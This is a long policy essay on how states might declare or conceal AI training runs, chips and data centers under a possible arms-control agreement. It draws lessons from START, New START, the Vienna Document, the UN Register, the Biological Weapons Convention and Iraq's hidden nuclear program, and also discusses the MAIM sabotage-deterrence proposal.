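Green and Long's theory needs one change for AI. Their main worry is that an opponent who learns about a capability will find a defense against it. With a training method, the larger worry is that the opponent will copy it, so that the method still works for the state that invented it but no longer gives that state a lead. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this spread of technology as part of an exchange about *Conceal or Reveal?*.

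A state has the strongest reason to hide a better training algorithm, because a rival with enough chips could adopt it in weeks or months. Showing the results but hiding the method may not protect the secret for long, since a rival that knows something is possible can concentrate on finding out how. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed its o1 model, which works through problems step by step before answering, without publishing the method. The following January, DeepSeek released a model with similar results on many tests.

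Green and Long's reason for hiding a capability may also apply to a model's discoveries. If a classified model found a flaw in software that a rival's armed forces use, the rival could fix the flaw once it found out. The code-breaking progress that led three companies to pause their work at the American government's request is a similar case, since a state that learned its encryption was weak could start replacing it.

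The size of a state's computing clusters is a better candidate for disclosure, because rivals can already see large sites from space and need years to build their own power plants and chip factories. A government that wanted to attract allies could publish the size of its clusters and offer partners access to them. It might also hope that a rival would decide it could not catch up. But the Sputnik episode suggests that the rival's leaders might instead use the announcement to win more money for their own program.

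How the rival responds depends on what it thinks it can still achieve. A government that believes it has lost the race for good might negotiate, but one that thinks it is a year behind, and that the next large training run will decide the outcome, has a strong reason to speed up. At the time of the American publicity about submarines in the 1980s, the Soviet Union found it technically difficult to catch up. The estimated gap between the best open-weight and closed AI models in early December 2026 was three months, which is easier to close than the Soviet gap was.

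Classified models are the easiest to exaggerate because nobody outside the government can test them. Customers can test a commercial model, so they soon notice if a company overstates what its model can do. A state that had fallen behind could hint at a military model well beyond anything on sale. It could also stage a demonstration on tasks chosen to suit the model.

### Threatening to sabotage the other side's AI

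In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Each government would expect this and hold back.

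Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival could attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing which projects are threatening, explaining in advance how they would escalate, and building large data centers away from cities.

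*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* counts MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. This stretches the term, because MAIM doesn't require any state to sign an agreement or accept a limit. But like an arms-control agreement, MAIM needs a reliable view of the other side's work.

A government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. It also has to know roughly how far the project has progressed, because attacking too early looks like aggression and attacking too late fails. Barnett and Scher think these projects are probably highly visible at present, since frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, which might make deterrence unstable.

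They also point out that the projects' security must be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and sabotage it. A laboratory can't easily set its defenses at that level, particularly when better protection against thieves also keeps out foreign intelligence services.

MAIM gives a government a reason to hide its most important project, because rivals threaten the projects they can see. The government could split training among several sites, place one underground, or present a military run as commercial work. Each step reduces the visibility that deterrence depends on. A rival then has to act on weaker evidence, so it might attack a harmless data center or miss the dangerous one.

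Defenders of the idea can answer that secret projects are still hard to supply, and that a state which moved its work underground would alarm its rivals before it finished. This answer is strong for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but weaker if a new algorithm greatly reduces that number or if the decisive step is further training of an existing model.

Even with good visibility, a government might doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would bomb its data centers over a training run, since the attack could start a war. Sabotage would also delay the project without removing the knowledge behind it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world that relies on such threats and under an American national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower with the threats, which would slow development. They say thinking about the idea is at an early stage,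 and ask whether it could lead to a verified agreement.

A report-and-review agreement could help with the visibility problem. A state not seeking dominance would want its rivals to know this, and could easily tell them through an accurate declaration. But a state seeking dominance would want to leave the relevant run out of its declaration, since reporting it might provoke an attack. Under threat of sabotage, declarations would therefore be most reliable for the projects that worry rivals least.

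### What each motive does to a declaration

In the reference case, a government's reason for managing its secrets affects what it writes down.

| Motive | Likely effect on the declaration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a rival copying a method, fixing a weakness or attacking a project | Omission | The state leaves out an intelligence agency's run |
| Keep enemies unsure whether it is weak or strong | Vagueness | The state gives wide ranges and won't explain unused computing time |
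| Look stronger than it is | Inflation | The state reports a run that never took place, or chips it doesn't own |
| Make use of a real lead | Uneven detail | The state describes its largest clusters fully and its methods hardly at all |

The same government may do several of these things at once. It could hide a new method, overstate its number of chips and stay vague about which runs served the armed forces.

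Reviewers who worry about secret programs will look for omissions. They will search satellite images for unlisted data centers and ask what known clusters were doing when the state reported no run. These checks can't reveal invented entries, such as empty buildings listed as data centers.

To catch exaggerated claims, reviewers have to ask for evidence that each declared item exists. Suppose a state reports a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, completed in 90 days on 100,000 H100s. Even at full speed, those chips could perform only about 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, so the report must be wrong. If the state claimed 400,000 chips instead, the run would be possible at about a third of peak speed. The reviewers would then have to look for the cluster, which would draw roughly 500 megawatts or more, as much as a large power station unit produces. Satellite images should show whether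 a site that size exists.

Such checks can expose false claims about computing power, but not about what the trained model can do. A state could complete a real training run, report it accurately, and exaggerate the model's military value elsewhere. An agreement that asked states to describe their models' abilities would give them a formal place to make such claims.

A state can also exaggerate its capabilities without intending to deceive foreigners. In Iraq, scientists and officials exaggerated the merits of military projects to win Saddam's support, and commanders regularly overstated how ready their units were. An AI laboratory competing for government money has similar incentives. The ministry that compiles the state's declaration may pass on inflated figures in good faith, especially if secrecy rules prevent it from checking them.

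The missile gap is a reason for reviewers to take inflated declarations seriously, even though a state that claims too much is not concealing a weapon. A rival that believed an inflated declaration could respond with a larger program of its own, and would have an official document to justify the expense.

Aggregate declarations are the easiest to inflate because they name no site that reviewers could check. If a state claimed two enormous secret runs in this way, its rival would not know whether the state had revealed a powerful program or made one up.

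## What have states told each other about their armed forces under START, the Vienna Document and the UN Register?

Soviet secrecy in the 1950s allowed American forecasters to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles by hundreds. The two countries began exchanging figures on their weapons with SALT II, an arms treaty they signed in 1979, which came with a simple database of the weapons it limited. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010) describes how later agreements added more detail and then inspectors.

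START and its successor, New START, covered long-range nuclear weapons and combined declarations with legal limits and inspections. The Vienna Document covers armies and air forces in Europe and Central Asia, but sets few limits and provides for only a small number of visits. The UN Register of Conventional Arms covers the arms trade, and nobody inspects what states report to it. The Vienna Document and the Register are closer than the START treaties to the reference case, which requires reporting but does not cap training.

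### START's database

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. It took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009. Each side gave the other a list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and updated it every six months. Between updates, each side generally had to report changes within five days. Each missile for mobile launchers carried a unique serial number that let the other side follow it from one site to another.

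American and Russian inspectors checked the lists at each other's bases. They could also visit suspect sites, count the warheads on a randomly chosen missile at short notice, and keep a permanent watch outside plants that assembled mobile missiles. Woolf describes the result as a record of each weapon from its entry into the force to its destruction under agreed rules.

The two sides also shared telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Analysts could use it to work out the missile's launch weight, how long its engines burned, and how many times it maneuvered to release a warhead. START banned encrypting this data in almost all tests and required both sides to exchange the tapes. Telemetry came closer than anything else they declared to information about weapons still in development.

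The declarations became more useful with time. When negotiations began, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and feared that some would stay hidden. By 2010 it had counted Russian missiles for 15 years and worried much less. Woolf adds that any missiles hidden before START would have been old by then and probably poorly maintained.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows that a declared total can reveal very little. It limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but did not define which warheads counted. Each government decided what to count and declared that number, and according to Woolf neither could confirm the other's figure, even while START's inspections were still running.

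### How New START worked

New START took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had made the required cuts by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

Twice a year, each side declared its total of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each base. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists these duties and explains how they worked with the inspections. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Up to ten of them, called Type One inspections, checked deployed weapons at their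 bases:

1. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried.
2. The inspectors picked one missile.
3. The host let them see the front end and count the warheads.

The host had to declare its warhead counts before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country had 400 deployed missiles and secretly put one extra warhead on 40 of them. If inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). The country would have taken that risk to gain 40 warheads, less than 3 percent of the treaty limit. It could lower the risk by confining the extra warheads to a few bases, but the State Department still thought the risk of being caught helped deter false declarations.

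Satellite analysts also learned from the notifications where to look. Every missile and bomber now carried a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its plant at Votkinsk, then report its arrival, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START itself, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment to block their monitoring, though it allowed ordinary cover at missile bases.

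New START cut the sharing of missile test data to no more than five launches a year for each side. Russia had resisted sharing any because it was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so the same rule would have revealed more about Russia. Robert Gates, then the American defense secretary, said the United States did not need the data to verify the new limits. The two sides agreed to keep sharing a little of it for the sake of openness.

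### What the public could see

Under START and New START, each government told its rival far more than it told its own citizens. New START let each party publish the main totals and data about its own forces, but neither could publish site diagrams, unique identifiers or the coordinates of bases unless both agreed. START's annexes similarly barred each side from publishing the other's test data and most of its notifications (State Department, *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* and *Releasability of Telemetric Information*).

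The public learned less under New START than under START. Kristensen recalls in *New START Data Exchange* that the American government released START's detailed list of weapons and sites to anyone who asked. After the first New START exchange, an official told Kristensen that all the exchanges were classified. The State Department later published totals for both countries and, as Defense Daily reported, a breakdown by weapon type.

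Confidential exchange is a useful precedent for AI, because a government may give a rival a list of data centers that it would not show to terrorists, criminals or competing companies. The drawback is that independent researchers cannot check the list for errors.

### What the two countries never declared

New START counted warheads on missiles but not those in storage, and neither side had to list its stored warheads for the other. In *No Losers*, Perkovich puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 warheads each, more than twice the 1,550 that each country could deploy. Some governments have separately published totals for their warheads or plutonium.

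Even for deployed weapons, the declared figure depended on a rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons for its bombers, of which it declared only several dozen under this rule. The declarations were still correct and complete by the treaty's definitions.

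The United States could also use its stored warheads to expand its deployed force without building new missiles. It has 400 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Loading those fully would raise the total from 400 to 800 warheads, though the work would take considerable time and money.

Shorter-range nuclear weapons were outside the treaty too. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) proposed small agreements to fill some of the gaps. Russia and the United States would confidentially exchange their numbers of sea-launched cruise missiles twice a year and let each other inspect a few warhead stores declared empty. Either state could veto a site, which would protect secrets but also let a state keep inspectors out of a store that matters.

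New START did not require either country to declare its research. A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, a missile silo when workers installed and closed its door, and a submarine's launchers when the submarine entered the water. Warhead designs, laboratory work and missiles still in design were not in the database. If one country thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but the other had no duty to volunteer the information.

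### What happened when Russia stopped reporting

On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On February 28, 2023, Russia notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but withheld its own data that March and stopped sending notifications on June 1.

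Russia said it would still respect the limits and keep announcing test launches of long-range missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. A separate 1988 agreement covers these notices. They also protect the country that gives them, since its rival might otherwise mistake a test for an attack.

The suspension showed roughly how useful the declarations had been. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. But it could not certify that Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads, and thought that it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. The United States could therefore still use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large buildup, but not a small excess. The State Department acknowledged that data and inspections would have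 reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. It also did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security.

New START could not be extended again, and its expiry on February 5, 2026, left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not accept the offer, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one.

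The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no basis for early disarmament negotiations, the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognized nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

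The Federation of American Scientists considers a return of inspectors implausible in the near future, and describes a proposal for countries to verify numbers of launchers and bombers with satellites and other remote sensors. Remote sensing might work for silos and airfields, but it would not restore the warhead counts, which inspectors could make only by looking inside.

### The Vienna Document

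The Vienna Document is a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes the United States, Canada and the Central Asian republics. It grew out of a 1986 agreement in Stockholm, under which the Cold War alliances began giving each other data on military exercises and admitting observers to some of them. States adopted the first version in 1990 and the current one in 2011.

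Under the Vienna Document, each state sends all the others a description every December of its land and air forces in the zone as of the coming January 1. It lists units down to the level of a brigade or air wing, with their locations, peacetime strength and major weapons, as well as plans to deploy new types of major equipment. Each state also reports its defense policy, force plans and military budget. The zone includes Russia only as far as the Urals, and American and Canadian forces only if stationed in Europe. The exchange does not cover warships or nuclear weapons.

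States must also announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers to the largest. Reaching any one of these figures is enough:

| Forces in the exercise | Notify other states | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Large artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

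Other states can check the annual data by sending a small team to visit a declared unit for up to 12 hours. A state must accept one of these evaluation visits a year for every 60 units it reports, up to a maximum of 15. States can also ask to inspect an area where they suspect an unannounced exercise. The host can keep inspectors away from sensitive points. After three such inspections in a calendar year, it can refuse any more until January.

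### How states got around the thresholds

Russia and Belarus said that 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad 2017 exercise, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires states to invite observers. Western officials estimated the true number at 60,000 to 100,000. Russia was running other exercises at the same time, and Western governments accused it of splitting one large exercise into several small ones. The accusation was hard to settle because the Vienna Document does not say clearly when simultaneous exercises count as one.

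The Vienna Document leaves a wider gap for surprise drills. If commanders give their troops no advance warning, a state need not notify other states until the drill begins, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. This exception lets armies test their readiness. Russia used it for a drill of about 150,000 troops in late February 2014, while its soldiers were taking control of Crimea.

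In February 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, some of them in Belarus for a joint exercise that Moscow said was below the Vienna Document's thresholds. Ukraine used a procedure in the document that obliges a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia gave no explanation and invaded later that month. The warning governments received came mainly from satellites and American intelligence. The procedure let Ukraine formally ask for an explanation and showed other states that Russia would not give one, but Ukraine could require nothing further.

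Russia stopped taking part in the annual exchange after its invasion of Ukraine, starting with the data due for 2023, and Ukraine can't receive ordinary visits during the war. Other European states still exchange data and host each other, which mostly reassures countries that are already allies. Belarus has been an exception among Russia's partners, inviting foreign observers, including American officers, to its part of the Zapad exercise in September 2025. Belarus said about 7,000 troops were training on its territory, while Vladimir Putin put the number across the whole exercise at 100,000.

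### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, after Iraq had used weapons bought from many countries to invade Kuwait. The idea was that governments would notice if a state began to accumulate arms at a destabilizing rate. By May 31 each year, the Register asks every UN member to report its imports and exports of the previous year in seven categories:

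- battle tanks
- armored combat vehicles
- large-caliber artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

States may add small arms. The reports are public, and nobody visits a state to check them.

The Register mainly covers arms transfers between countries. It only invites states to report their military holdings and what they buy from their own factories, and most do not. A country that imports all its tanks therefore reveals nearly its whole tank force over the years, while a country that builds its own can add thousands without reporting any. Most Arab governments have stayed out, objecting that the Register omits weapons of mass destruction and therefore Israel's nuclear arsenal.

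More than 100 states reported to the UN Register each year in the early 2000s, peaking at about 125. Since the mid-2010s, fewer than 70 have reported in most years, roughly a third of the UN's members or less. Officials have blamed fatigue, weak political interest and the separate reports due under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. The fall matters less for major weapons, because most of the largest exporters have reported for most of the Register's history and their entries also name the buyers. China, though, stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s in protest at American entries for arms sold to Taiwan.

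In principle, each sale should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's reports to the UN Register, so that readers can check one against the other. The two reports often differ, even when both states report honestly. An exporter may count 40 armored vehicles when it signs over ownership in December, while the importer counts 36 when they arrive in March because it classes the other four as ambulances. Such mismatches are so common that deliberate concealment would not stand out.

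### What states were willing to declare

In all three arrangements, states mostly declared equipment that they had already deployed or sold, and that others could count. Rivals could often see much of it. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, and an armored brigade is hard to hide from neighboring states for long. Acton and colleagues similarly argue that exchanging numbers of sea-launched missiles would carry little risk because it would not reveal a capability unknown to the other side.

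New START's warhead counts went further, supplying information that the State Department stressed satellites and other national technical means could not provide on their own. But both governments knew that missiles carried warheads, and inspectors learned only how many, not how the warheads were built. States shared almost nothing about research. The main exceptions were the telemetry, which the country with more new missiles tried to stop sharing, and the yearly declarations on biological research that states make under a different treaty.

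If an intelligence agency trained a model on a cluster that its rival had never noticed, declaring the run would fail Acton's test because it would disclose a capability the rival didn't know about. It would also break with almost all this practice by disclosing work that is closer to research than to deployment.

### How far AI resembles declared weapons

AI depends on physical things that a state could count, but the resemblance weakens as a declaration moves from hardware to software.

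| AI asset | Closest declared item | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Missiles with serial numbers | A few manufacturers make them, and each could carry an identifier | There are millions, and buyers can resell them |
| Data centers | Missile bases | Large ones are fixed and visible from space | The building does not reveal what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Missile test flights | Each has a date and a size | Radar can't follow a training run |
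| Trained models | Warheads in storage | A state can keep them ready for later use | Anyone with the file can copy it |

#### Chips

A state could use New START's method to track chips. Manufacturers would record each chip as it left the factory, much as Russia announced missiles leaving Votkinsk, and owners would report when it moved. But New START covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, while a chip registry would have to track millions of chips, each small enough to fit in a suitcase and most owned by companies.

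Small errors would also matter more in chip counts than in warhead counts. If Russia had 1 percent more warheads than it declared, it would have about 15 extra, which would hardly change the military balance. If a state declared one million H100s and left out 10,000, also 1 percent, the missing chips would equal the cluster in the earlier example, which could fit about a dozen runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP into a year. Setting the threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> would solve this problem, because the same chips would need almost eight years for one run, but it would also exempt many smaller runs that a rival might want to know about.

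Time would help reviewers here, as it did under START, because a hidden stock of chips loses value as newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Better algorithms partly offset that loss.

An AI agreement would share the UN Register's weakness if states declared only chip imports and exports. Chinese and American reports would both show China's purchases from Nvidia, but not the chips that Huawei made and sold in China. To include those chips, the agreement would have to cover holdings, which most states have never agreed to publish in the Register.

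#### Data centers

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that disclosing the locations of data centers should be politically manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites. Perkovich mentions a 1988 agreement under which India and Pakistan exchange lists of civilian nuclear facilities and promise not to attack them. A similar promise could make it easier for rivals to list large data centers, particularly while some strategists propose threatening to sabotage them.

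These precedents are good evidence that states will disclose large, known sites. They are weaker evidence about secret sites, since India and Pakistan choose which facilities to list. A list of sites also doesn't show what each one does. Under the treaty, an inspector needed only to count a missile's warheads, which he could do by looking at its front. Counting 10,000 chips in a data center would show how much computing was possible, but the inspector would still have to find out what the chips had computed.

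#### Training runs and models

Each training run, like a missile test, is a single event that a government could announce beforehand. But missile tests take place in the open sky, where the other side can record them even without notice, so a false report would be easy to catch. Advance notice of a missile test also keeps the other side from mistaking it for an attack. A state gains less from announcing a training run, unless it fears that a rival will attack its data centers out of ignorance.

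Reporting training runs would also burden the two sides unequally, as sharing telemetry did. The country that trains more new models would reveal more, and might object for the same reason Russia did.

The Vienna Document's thresholds suggest how a state might avoid reporting without lying outright. A laboratory could stop a run at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, save the model, and resume training a month later as a separate project. Negotiators could block this by counting all the compute used for a model and its predecessors. They would need a definition of "predecessor" that both sides could apply, and no state has yet had to agree on one for a secret model.

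Finished models least resemble the items on the old lists. A stored warhead is one object in one place, but an agency could copy a model file to another network and leave the original where it was. Perkovich says states can't verifiably limit offensive computer code, and can at most agree not to attack certain targets or not to let harmful code spread. States probably can't verifiably count models either, though they could still declare the training runs that produced them.

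#### Starting with a weak agreement

Baker is more hopeful about verifying AI agreements than this comparison suggests, at least for training that needs thousands of specialized chips. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. With enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data, Baker finds that the problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those negotiators overcame in the nuclear case. However, those nuclear systems use inspections or worldwide sensors, and their record would not include failures that nobody discovered.

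Baker also observes that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. On this view, a modest reporting agreement for AI would be worth having even if it missed classified work, because its parties could extend it later.

The Vienna Document and the Register have not developed that way. Many OSCE states proposed lower thresholds and more inspections in the 2010s, but Russia would not agree, and the text has not been fully revised since 2011. The Register's categories have widened slightly, but the number of states reporting has fallen by about half. START's inspections came at the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the West and were willing to open sites their predecessors had kept closed. An AI agreement that begins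 with reports alone would need a similar political change before it could cover classified programs.

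## What happened when states hid weapons programs behind their declarations?

Under START, neither the United States nor Russia caught the other in a large lie. But the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria each joined a treaty banning a kind of weapon, told the other members they were complying, and secretly kept or developed that weapon. Outsiders took between nine and seventeen years to confirm the three programs, and much of what they learned came from defectors and wars. The false declarations helped outsiders most when they were detailed and someone had the right to check them.

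### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, and at first it did not require declarations. In 1975 a Soviet delegate told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the country had no biological weapons, and for more than a decade other governments had little else to examine.

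Soviet leaders began expanding their program at about the time they signed the convention. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which made real medicines and vaccines and used that work as cover for weapons research. The whole program, including the military institutes and several ministries, employed perhaps 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built plants that could produce some of these agents by the ton. The staff and output figures are rough because they come largely from former insiders.

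In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows, and the Soviet government repeated that explanation, which some American scientists found plausible. The convention also lets a member complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there.

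Partly because of such disputes, the convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange forms every year as a confidence-building measure. The forms covered high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, published research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the members added defensive research programs, vaccine plants, national laws, and any offensive or defensive work since 1946. States are politically but not legally bound to file the forms, and nobody is assigned to check what they write.

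The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange of declarations in 1987 and presented its work as peaceful or defensive. Readers had little chance of detecting the deception, because a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb.

The secret came out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the specialists saw test chambers and production capacity that did not fit the official explanation.

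In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program and banned it. Russia then reported offensive work from 1946 to March 1992 on the new form for past programs. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, defected to the United States and supplied far more detail than the form.

Alibek, a senior Soviet official, later wrote that he had long assumed the Americans had a secret program too. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969 and said so, but he was not convinced until he toured American sites in December 1991.

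The Russian admission was incomplete. Russia never let foreign experts into its main military biological institutes, and a 1992 agreement with Britain and the United States on mutual visits collapsed within a few years. The State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, attribute the convention's failure to its lack of verification and its heavy reliance on self-reporting. This is hard to dispute as far as detection goes, because the declaration forms contributed nothing to the discovery. But once Pasechnik had talked, the legal ban let Britain and the United States accuse Gorbachev of breaking a promise. Without it, they could only have objected to the weapon itself. The lie about Sverdlovsk could also be checked. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian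 scientists mapped where the victims had been and found them in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that bad meat would not produce.

### The forms today

The number of states filing the forms has risen steadily for about a decade. CBW Events (2025), a website that reports on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, counted 106 in 2023, 113 in 2024 (about 60 percent of the convention's members), and 101 in 2025 at the time of writing.

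The content of the forms has changed less, and members last revised it in 2011, according to a United Nations briefing. The United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* explains that the public can read a state's form only if that state agrees. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, attributes the forms' limited value partly to low participation, doubts about whether the forms are accurate and complete, and a shortage of analysis. Better analysis might turn up mistakes, but a state that wants to hide a laboratory can still leave it off the form.

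Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add inspections. A negotiating group worked on a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect companies' confidential information. The group needed consensus, so the rejection ended its work, according to CBW Events. A current working group's mandate again includes verification and possible legally binding measures, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But the members' 2025 annual meeting dealt only with procedure. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke about this outcome and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

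Of the precedents that cover research, the information forms are the closest to the reference case, and they have not developed into anything stronger in forty years.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and it let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. Most of that material was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large site near Baghdad. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, and Iraq then began a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb.

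Inspectors usually visited Iraq's Tuwaitha site twice a year, counted the declared fuel and found it all present. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were developing enrichment equipment and separating small amounts of plutonium. Routine inspections covered only agreed points where Iraq kept declared material, and the agency did not use its power to ask for more. Similarly, AI reviewers could correctly confirm every declared training run at a data center while staff did unlisted work in a second hall next door.

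Iraq also planned to misuse the material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to turn its highly enriched reactor fuel into a single bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there, because Iraq had not yet diverted it. The inspection confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct that day, but did not reveal what Iraq planned to do before the next one. The Gulf War stopped the work.

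The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq at first denied doing any undeclared nuclear work. Then an Iraqi defector described huge magnets used to enrich uranium, and American satellites watched Iraq moving equipment from site to site. In June inspectors caught up with a convoy and photographed the magnets on trucks while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted in July that it had been trying three ways of enriching uranium. It did not admit its crash plan to build a bomb until 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs.

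Before the war, foreign intelligence agencies had done little better than the inspectors. According to a postwar survey for the US Air Force, American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later found more than 20 nuclear sites.

The declarations Iraq filed before 1991 probably did harm, because the clean inspection results gave other governments a reason to relax. Iraq's false denial in April 1991 was more useful, because by then inspectors could go and look. They disproved it within three months, and their photographs left Iraq little choice but to file a new declaration. Inspectors had this access only because Iraq had lost a war, and no country would accept such terms voluntarily.

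### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's older system had missed undeclared facilities in several countries, although every program involved either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon, according to Baker. Iraq's was the case that persuaded governments to strengthen the system. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. More than 140 states now have one in force. It changes what a state must declare and where inspectors can go:

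- A state describes every building on a nuclear site, including buildings that contain no nuclear material.
- It reports nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment.
- Inspectors can ask to enter any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. The host can ask for managed access.
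- Inspectors can take environmental samples, such as wipes from walls and equipment, which may contain traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium.

With these powers, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door.

The wider access also lets the agency draw a broader conclusion than it could have drawn about Iraq in 1990. For a state with only the older agreement, the agency's conclusion normally covers only declared material. For a state with the protocol, the agency may reach its full conclusion after a long evaluation, if it finds no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

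The protocol's main weakness is that a state with something to hide can decline to join, or can stop cooperating. Iran had no protocol in force when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations. As in the Soviet case, the tip came from outside the system, but this time inspectors could follow it up.

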